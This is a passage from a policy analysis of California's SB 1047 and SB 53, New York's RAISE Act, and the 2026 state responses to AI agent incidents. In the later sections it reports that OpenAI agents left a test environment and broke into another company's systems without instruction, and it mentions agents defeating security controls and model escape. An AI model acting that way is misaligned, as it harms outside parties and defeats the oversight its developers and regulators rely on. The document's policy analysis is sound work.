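| Penalties | Up to 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, even without harm | Mostly shrank |
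| Cloud companies | Check the identity of very large customers | None | Vanished |
| CalCompute | Plan a public computing cluster | The same | Survived |

Both bills require a written safety plan. In SB 1047 the plan was one way of meeting a standard of care, but SB 53 has no such standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that, under SB 53, a company could write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Wiener accepted this reading in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast on AI law, but expected few or no companies to try it because of the bad publicity.

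SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. Under SB 1047, a developer that broke its safety duties would have faced a civil penalty only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat, though some violations of the whistleblower rules could have brought a penalty without either. Under SB 53, a large developer that ignores its own framework or lies about it can owe up to $1 million even if nobody gets hurt. Anthropic had proposed something similar in July 2024, and that proposal would have looked much like SB 53 without its liability provisions.

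The maximum penalties differ greatly, though. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

### How the defeat may have helped

Newsom set up an expert group when he vetoed SB 1047, and the group's report shaped the transparency rules that Wiener added to SB 53 in July 2025. Wiener said he had crafted the bill to match the group's findings, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, and the law cites the report.

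It is less clear that Wiener needed the report. His 2023 outline had already required companies to give the state their safety plans, and he told KQED in early 2025, "We can't wait until the summer to introduce a bill." He would have proposed something anyway. SB 53 would plausibly have failed without the report, mainly because the report showed him what Newsom might accept.

People may have found SB 53 reasonable because they remembered SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "much narrower than its predecessor", and TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* observed that Silicon Valley did not seem to be fighting it. While the bill was still awaiting Newsom's decision, Meta told TechCrunch that it was a step towards balanced regulation, so the company's friendlier tone began before the signing.

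The industry also complained more quietly about SB 53. In 2024 opponents had publicly attacked SB 1047 over liability and the supposed threat to startups. In 2025, according to Transformer's sources, they mostly went to Wiener's office to object to paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and conflicting state laws.

But SB 53 was milder, and companies might have reacted the same way if they had never seen SB 1047. The comparison could also have hurt the bill. Transformer warned in September 2025 that lobbyists and Ron Conway might convince Newsom that SB 53 was too similar to the bill he had already rejected. The contrast with SB 1047 plausibly helped SB 53, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the milder text.

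Some of the people and groups behind SB 53 had gained experience on SB 1047. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors returned for SB 53, and Nathan Calvin worked on both bills. In a statement from his office on the day SB 1047 was vetoed, Senator Scott Wiener predicted that the coalition's work would "continue to bear fruit". Calvin said in the same release that the bill had "inspired a national movement".

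Experienced people carried over from the SB 1047 campaign to the SB 53 campaign. But they gained that experience by campaigning and would have had it even if Newsom had signed SB 1047, so the claim that the defeat trained them is unsupported. Wiener said in the podcast that the fight had been "exceptionally painful" and that some of his supporters had left him over it.

**Knowing what to give up.** Wiener had tried to learn the industry's objections before he introduced SB 1047. He said he texted a link to his 2023 outline to venture capitalists and senior people in technology, and "you could hear a pin drop." He then sent a draft of the bill to several people who later opposed it, and some of them told him it looked reasonable. By his account, serious opposition began only when some large accounts on X attacked the bill, a few months after he introduced it.

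By 2025, Senator Scott Wiener was saying that SB 1047 had failed because it was a liability law, and "that didn't fly." He began SB 53 with the two least controversial parts of the old bill, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. Anthropic said it had considered the "lessons learned" from SB 1047 before endorsing SB 53.

There is documented evidence that the fight over SB 1047 changed how Wiener wrote SB 53. The veto message seems to have influenced him less. He dropped liability, which the message hadn't mentioned, and kept the computing threshold, even though Newsom's main complaint was about regulating models by their size. Transformer argued that SB 53 answered this complaint by regulating companies rather than models, but the law still applies only to companies that train a large enough model. Wiener may have heard other objections from the governor's office in private, or he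 may have learned more from the companies than from the governor.

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California would not abandon its responsibility. That promise would have made it hard for him to justify vetoing SB 53, which was based on his own experts' advice, and it plausibly influenced his decision to sign. But it was loose enough to leave him many options. He had called for "severe consequences" for bad actors, yet he signed a bill with a maximum fine of $1 million, which is hardly severe.

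### What the veto cost

Supporters of SB 1047 don't think its defeat helped them. In autumn 2026, after the OpenAI agent incident, Wiener, then running for Congress, told Mission Local that his critics had been wrong to dismiss the risks as science fiction. Calvin said that if SB 1047 had passed, work on mandatory audits could already have started, and companies would have had to do more to prevent a loss of control. A former OpenAI employee, whom Mission Local did not name, said that "very roughly" the bill would have sped up the state's AI policy by about two years.

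The bill's text suggests a shorter delay. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so most of the developers' duties under SB 1047 would have begun in January 2025, a year before those in SB 53. SB 1047's audits and penalties for harm would not have begun until 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect, so during 2025 the Attorney General would have had to rely mainly on injunctions and damages. The former employee may have counted the delay differently, since SB 53 still required no audits two years after the veto.

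The stronger duties were a bigger loss than the extra year. SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have. It is harder to say how much safety was lost, because that depends on how well auditors and the Attorney General would have done their jobs. If signed, SB 1047 could also have faced lawsuits or strengthened the campaign in Congress for a moratorium on state AI laws. The bill stated that it would not apply where federal law preempted it.

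In February 2026, Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He could believe this and still prefer SB 1047 and think its veto was a mistake.

Some critics of SB 1047 were happier with SB 53. Dean Ball, by then a former White House AI adviser, told TechCrunch it was a "victory for reasonable voices". He told Transformer he was about 75% confident it would become law by the end of September. He also thought it could be worth doing, especially without federal leadership.

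Someone with Ball's views lost little from the veto, because it stopped a bill he disliked and left room for one he could accept. His support for SB 53 also shows that at least one prominent opponent of SB 1047 objected to that bill's contents rather than to state laws on frontier AI in general.

### Would California have passed a law anyway?

Much of what helped SB 53 had little to do with the veto. Congress had tried to stop states from regulating AI, which gave Newsom a reason to defend the state's powers. Complying with the bill had also become easier. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that publishing a safety framework was already a best practice among the major developers. Transformer noted that most of them, though not Meta, had signed the European Union's code of practice, which obliges them to write such frameworks but not to publish them in full.

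These changes are documented, but it is only plausible that they would have been enough to produce a law without the earlier fight. Wiener could reply that the fight caused some of them, since he said after the veto that SB 1047 had forced the major labs to "get specific" about protecting the public. But Anthropic had its safety policy before he introduced the bill, and companies had already made safety promises to the White House in 2023.

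Perhaps Wiener could have won a transparency law in 2024 if he had asked for one. That September, Newsom signed a bill requiring developers to publish information about their training data, so he didn't object to every disclosure rule. Anthropic wanted published safety protocols, and even Zoe Lofgren had supported parts of SB 1047.

The idea that a modest bill would have passed in 2024 is plausible but untested. If it is right, Wiener needed only a smaller bill, and SB 1047 didn't have to be defeated first. But there are also reasons to doubt it. OpenAI and the business coalition argued at the time that frontier safety belonged to the federal government, an objection that also applied to a modest state bill. Wiener said Newsom's office wasn't negotiating with him. The expert group also cited developers' own warnings about biological weapons, several of which came out only in 2025.

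### New York's RAISE Act

New York offers a partial comparison, because its governor had not vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before Wiener added the transparency rules to SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and state Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the New York bill.

The June text was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered companies that use distillation, which means using a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the bill's authors wanted to make sure it applied to companies such as China's DeepSeek.

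Opponents of New York Senate Bill S6953B asked Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, to veto it. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) wrote on 17 June for the trade group NetChoice that the bill would add to a patchwork of state rules and misplace liability on developers. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that by November, groups that had failed to stop the bill in the legislature were pressing her to reject it. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) named Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, among the companies concentrating their lobbying spending on bills like this one.

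Both sides also raised money for Hochul. Dayen reported in The American Prospect that Ron Conway and Tech:NYC, the local industry association, had recently held fundraisers for her. Bores held one that raised $250,000. The super PAC Leading the Future ran an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. On 12 December, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published a letter from New York parents asking Hochul to sign the bill as passed. Some of the parents had lost children to what they called the harms of chatbots and social media.

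New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. In early December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole RAISE Act with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators won back several provisions before she signed the bill on 19 December. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she reportedly signed the text passed in June, and lawmakers agreed to pass the changes after they returned in 2026.

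| Subject | RAISE Act, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Agreed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Over $100 million of computing power for training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Revenue |
| Unsafe models | Ban on release | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What triggers a report | Evidence of an increased risk of harm | Mostly actual harm | An incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
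| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the agreed version also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle risks. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can issue rules and is funded by fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The sponsors therefore got more than SB 53 provides but lost the ban on releasing unsafe models.

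Hochul's reason for wanting the rewrite is uncertain. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared her, while her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. According to Dayen, a Tech:NYC representative had recently asked for a bill closer to California's. But Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording, so Hochul's proposal apparently went further than the group had asked.

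New York's legislature passed a strict frontier AI bill without an earlier veto in the state. Its governor then refused the strictest duties and accepted a law based mainly on transparency, much as Newsom did. This counts against the claim that a state must defeat a strong bill before it can pass a weaker one.

New York also shows how much procedure can matter. Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act within weeks because the state's process let her bargain over a bill that had already passed. Newsom could not do that with SB 1047. If he could have, he might have cut the bill down to something like SB 53 that autumn, although his office had shown little interest in negotiating.

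The June text of New York's RAISE Act seems to have borrowed from SB 1047, even though that bill had been vetoed, so New York is not an independent case. Both used the term "critical harm", a $100 million threshold and a 72-hour deadline. The RAISE Act's reportable incidents, as San Francisco Public Press describes them, also closely match the list in SB 1047. They include a model acting without a user's request and the theft or "escape" of a model. Wiener said in the podcast that he and his colleagues work with legislators from New York.

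SB 53 then influenced the final version of New York's RAISE Act. Hochul said the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework", as quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). SB 53 may also have made a veto less likely. MultiState had predicted that Newsom's signature would "give cover" for hers, and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that insiders thought an outright veto unlikely, especially after SB 53 passed. San Francisco Public Press reported that the people who had lobbied to weaken California's law turned to New York next.

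SB 53 helped both sides of the debate over New York's RAISE Act. Singer and Phillips-Robins had expected it to strengthen the act's supporters, who could argue that New York should at least match California. But Hochul also used SB 53 as a reason to ask for less than her legislature had passed. Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment with California in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), while Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

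If the veto of SB 1047 helped produce SB 53, it also helped produce the text that Hochul started from, so New York isn't an independent test of what would have happened without the veto. Still, two Democratic governors under pressure from many of the same companies and investors both accepted disclosure and declined to ban the release of unsafe models, and only Newsom had vetoed a bill first. This suggests that the veto probably affected when California got its law, and what the law was based on, more than whether the state got one.

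## The 2026 agent incidents and the return of rejected provisions

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered onerous. The order didn't suspend SB 53, because only Congress or a court could override it, and the Senate had voted 99–1 against a moratorium five months before the order. California officials were still applying the law in August.

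Outsiders can't easily judge how well SB 53 worked in those first months. They can read the safety frameworks that the biggest developers must publish. But companies report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts those reports from the California Public Records Act, according to the California Legislature's summary. If no reports become public, outsiders can't tell whether companies had no incidents, hid them or reported them in confidence.

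*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy. The law follows the "trust but verify" approach of Newsom's 2025 expert group. Ten months after it took effect, basic questions were still open, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort information about incidents. The report also concludes that California needs to make sure companies tell the government enough about serious incidents. Scott Singer was a lead writer of the expert group's report, so he had little reason to exaggerate the law's gaps.

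### An incident below the reporting threshold

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI disclosed the breach itself in late July, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own within days. SB 53 did not require the companies to report any of these incidents.

The Assembly privacy committee held a hearing on the OpenAI incident on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the break-in had caused no known injuries. Deception by a model is reportable even without an injury, but only if it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

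A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is fair, and Newsom's experts had wanted to keep out trivial reports, but an AI system breaking into another company without being instructed to is not trivial. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, complained more broadly that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

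### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the bill had several ways to involve the state. The text the legislature passed in 2024 mostly supports him on reporting. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several listed ways, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both of these seem to describe the incident, and the definition made no exception for models that a company was still testing.

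The words "demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm" leave some doubt about Wiener's claim. The break-in fell far short of the mass casualties or $500 million in damage that the bill described. Wiener could argue that agents able to break into one company's systems might next break into a power company's. OpenAI's lawyers could have replied that the incident revealed a risk without increasing it. Wiener's claim also holds only if the models involved were above the bill's computing and cost thresholds.

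If SB 1047 had applied, the state would probably have known sooner. OpenAI would have had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident had occurred. Mission Local reports that the company detected irregular activity in May, about two months before its public disclosure, though it may not have understood the activity at first.

It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the break-in. Some of its strictest duties applied only before a company used a model for something other than training or reasonable evaluation, and these agents were in an internal test. Developers would still have needed a safety protocol and, from January 2026, a yearly audit, which might have found the weakness in time.

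Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that it had ignored SB 53 in its questions, and that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." SB 53 does direct the Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, as the Governor of California (2025) pointed out when he signed it. But the department can only advise, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to widen the list of incidents. Gallegos also did not address Wiener's claim, because SB 53 could be easy to improve and still have missed an incident that SB 1047 would have caught.

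### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The words "once fought" fit SB 1047 better, since OpenAI never registered opposition to SB 53. Still, the request departed from the company's position in 2024, when it told Wiener that the safety of frontier models was a federal matter.

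OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents and keep stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. It defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition closely matches the summer's incident, but it would leave out an agent that defeated its own developer's controls without affecting anyone else.

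The safety explanation for this request is that OpenAI had learned that a model can do damage before its release, which SB 53 hardly addresses. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and it kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. Companies don't usually delay their own products for publicity, so these steps are better evidence of real concern than a LinkedIn post. Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request, because the idea that an unreleased model can be dangerous is still new to policymakers.

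The competitive explanation is that expensive rules protect companies that can afford them. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, said the new duties could become a "moat" against smaller developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made nearly the same point to Newsom a year earlier, arguing that large firms can absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often can't.

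But if the legislature kept SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold for most duties, startups would have little to fear. OpenAI may have been thinking more about its large rivals. It said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would require those rivals to adopt similar ones. Anthropic had defended SB 53 on similar grounds in 2025. Kimura himself thought both explanations could be true.

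OpenAI could have shown how much the safety reason mattered by promising to monitor its models during training whatever the legislature did. The Next Web reported that OpenAI hadn't said whether it would. The request also came in the last days of the session, and the definition of a reportable incident was still unchanged in mid-September.

### Employees, Congress and the Attorney General

In July, 1,134 people signed a letter asking Washington for a way to slow the race between AI companies. Mission Local describes the signers as employees of leading AI companies. Far more people signed this letter than the 2024 statement supporting SB 1047, which had about 120 signers. The new letter was outside pressure on the federal government and didn't ask Newsom for anything. It could only have influenced him indirectly, by making it harder to dismiss calls for regulation as coming from people who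 don't understand the technology.

One signer, who worked at Google DeepMind, still wanted government intervention after OpenAI's pause. The employee thought that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and that a rival such as xAI would never do so voluntarily. On 3 September Wiener, Alex Bores and other legislators also called for slower development at the frontier companies. Wiener was running for Congress, but the demand was consistent with what he had said for years. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI for records of the incident and received little.

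California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into OpenAI. An investigation carries powers that a letter or a hearing doesn't. SB 53's reporting threshold doesn't necessarily prevent him from acting, because the law also penalises large developers that break their own frameworks or mislead the public. Mission Local doesn't say which law he thought OpenAI might have broken.

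### Two audit laws that require no audits

SB 53 was one of several California bills to lose an audit requirement. *SB 813* (2026), a 1 July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists them and concludes that no AI bill requiring independent audits had become law in the state. It also quotes an explanation from CalChamber, TechNet and two other business associations, which had written that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, without proper standards or enough resources.

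Two bills in the legislature were meant to address that objection. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, dealt with organisations qualified to test AI systems, known as independent verification organisations. As it stood in July, the bill would also have set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards for auditors to apply. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors, with rules on independence and honesty.

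Supporters of McNerney's bill included the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of SB 53's sponsors, would support it if McNerney made changes. Encode wanted the legislature to appoint some of the commissioners because the governor would otherwise choose nearly all of them, and McNerney agreed. TechNet opposed the bill, arguing that it would add to a patchwork of state rules. CalChamber asked for amendments on the grounds that no seven people could know enough about all the industries that use AI.

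On 24 August, two weeks after the hearing on OpenAI, new amendments removed the commission and the state standards. They also made clear that no developer had to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the changes but still thought it premature for California to have its own framework. CalChamber had attacked the commission and TechNet had attacked the standards, so both the timing and the content of the amendments are consistent with industry influence, though nobody has shown who asked for them. Strikingly, the bill became weaker a month after the incident became public.

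Newsom signed both bills on 9 September. OpenAI said the same day that it supported them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a brief summary of other outlets' coverage, cites Politico as reporting that Anthropic also backed the legislation.

Only registered auditors will be able to carry out the audits that AB 1405 covers, once the register exists. SB 813 requires the state to set requirements for verification organisations. These laws set requirements for auditors, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements". The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework". Newsom connected the laws to the recent incidents when he signed them, but neither law would place a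 new duty on a developer that had the same kind of incident a year later.

Support for a law in Illinois shows that companies could have accepted more than SB 53 required. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that largely copies SB 53 but also requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, a duty the California legislature had cut from SB 53 the year before. OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly supported the Illinois law.

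The OpenAI incident also showed why voluntary access is a poor substitute for an audit. The company let in investigators from two AI research centres, METR and Redwood Research, but restricted them to 18 days of activity. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website. This doesn't mean their findings were wrong, but the developer decided what they could look at, and a law could take that decision away from it.

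### The September order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the audit bills, Newsom issued State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It moved the deadline for setting up the verification framework from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the one for the auditor register from January 2029 to 1 December 2027. It also gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise him on four possible changes to state law:

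- making large frontier developers host independent verifiers in their labs for regular audits
- having outsiders check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which verifiers would keep testing
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include the kinds of loss of control that companies had recently disclosed.

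Newsom was asking about yearly audits and a shutdown requirement, both of which he had rejected in 2024 as part of SB 1047. He was not yet imposing either. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* noted that the order did not require a shutoff.

On 23 September, Newsom named four expert advisers: Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Rob Reich of Stanford and Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). They had less than two months to judge specific proposals, whereas the expert group he set up after vetoing SB 1047 took almost nine months and declined to take a position on any bill.

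The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. The table's last column is based on the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed | Recommended in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | Not required | Required during training, development and deployment |
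| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | Not required | Verified shutdown plans, and state power to order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Include events that only raise the risk of harm | Mostly after harm | Wider than now |
| Safety standards | Reasonable care, with state guidance | Companies choose their own measures | The state sets a minimum |
| AI that designs its successor without human input | No specific limit | No specific limit | State power to cap it |
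| Liability | The Attorney General could sue for damages | None beyond ordinary law | Not among the announced proposals |

Some of these proposals go further than SB 1047. Wiener removed shutdown from the bill's list of court remedies in August 2024, while the new plan would let the state order a shutdown itself. But the announced proposals leave out liability, which the industry attacked most in 2024. Officials or outside experts would apply the revived provisions before a disaster, and the state would still have no special right to sue for damages afterward.

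The next day, the governor's office published a page of quotations praising the plan. Because the office chose them, they can't show how much opposition the proposals will meet, but some are informative. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI pointed out that the report leaves it to the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers, an important gap after the METR investigation. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, welcomed a recommendation to count heavy spending on AI research, not only revenue, when deciding which developers are large. This would cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue.

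None of the recommendations was law by early December. Xavier Becerra, who won the November election to succeed Newsom, promised that starting in January he would work quickly with the legislature on standards, verification, incident reports and shutdown powers. AVERI urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using the powers he already had.

The other AI bills that Newsom signed on 30 September mostly dealt with problems other than frontier safety. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists rules on firing workers by algorithm, workplace surveillance, clinical decisions and deepfakes. The closest to frontier safety is AB 1864, which requires gene synthesis companies to follow safety guidelines and check their customers. Lofgren and Eshoo had recommended roughly these controls in 2024 as an alternative to SB 1047. OpenAI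 had also backed a bill on screening against biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

### What moved Newsom

The incidents are the best-supported explanation. Newsom's order cites agents that defeated security measures and hacked other companies, and apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. One of its four questions is how to make incidents like the recent ones reportable, which is hard to explain without them. Newsom had also complained in 2024 that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, and by that standard the incidents gave him evidence he did not have when he vetoed it.

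But the incidents didn't produce a quick change. OpenAI disclosed the break-in in late July, the legislature loosened SB 813 in August, and in September Newsom's office was still defending SB 53 to reporters. If the incidents alone had persuaded Newsom, he could have asked for mandatory audits while SB 813 was still open to amendment. He may have needed more time, or he may have preferred a study to another fight at the end of the session.

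Companies had been growing more willing to accept regulation since before the incident became public. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models and for the power to block or reverse a release. He compared this to the regulation of aircraft. Two years earlier his company had asked Wiener to limit enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred. OpenAI was also asking for stricter rules, so Newsom could act with much less fear of seeming hostile to the industry. His order says that company leaders were among those inviting stricter regulation.

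The companies' consent explains the interest in audits better than the interest in a kill switch. OpenAI's August request included monitoring and cybersecurity but no kill switch, and the order went beyond that request. Consent also doesn't explain the timing, because Anthropic's essay and both companies' support for the Illinois law came months before Newsom acted.

Public alarm probably mattered too, but it is harder to connect to a decision. According to the order, the revelations had prompted "many Americans" to call for a slower pace and stricter rules. The polls that best document this concern in 2026 came out after he signed the order, so they can't have prompted it, though his staff may have seen others.

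Newsom's announcements repeatedly attack Trump, and on 30 September he signed another order declaring that California would keep using the term "artificial intelligence", a joke about the White House's preference for "super intelligence". Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) says that he released the November plan in Washington, although his office's announcement carries a Sacramento dateline. All this is consistent with the ambition of a likely presidential candidate, but also with a governor's belief that the federal government is failing to deal with a danger, a complaint Newsom had made when he signed SB 53.

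In 2024, Newsom worried that the wrong law might damage California's AI industry while he was still responsible for the state's economy. In 2026, with his term ending the following January, he could take credit for a strict plan and leave Becerra to negotiate it, enforce it and answer for its costs. This made recommending a plan much easier than signing SB 1047 would have been, though it doesn't mean the plan was insincere.

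Newsom never gave up his concern for the industry, at least in public. Near the top of the 2026 order, he repeated his veto message's count of leading AI companies in California, but this time he added that regulation and growth are "fully compatible". The incidents seem to have given him the reason to reopen the question, and the companies' new position made that claim easier to believe. If Anthropic and OpenAI had still been fighting audits in September, the same break-in might have led to only a narrow change to the incident rules.
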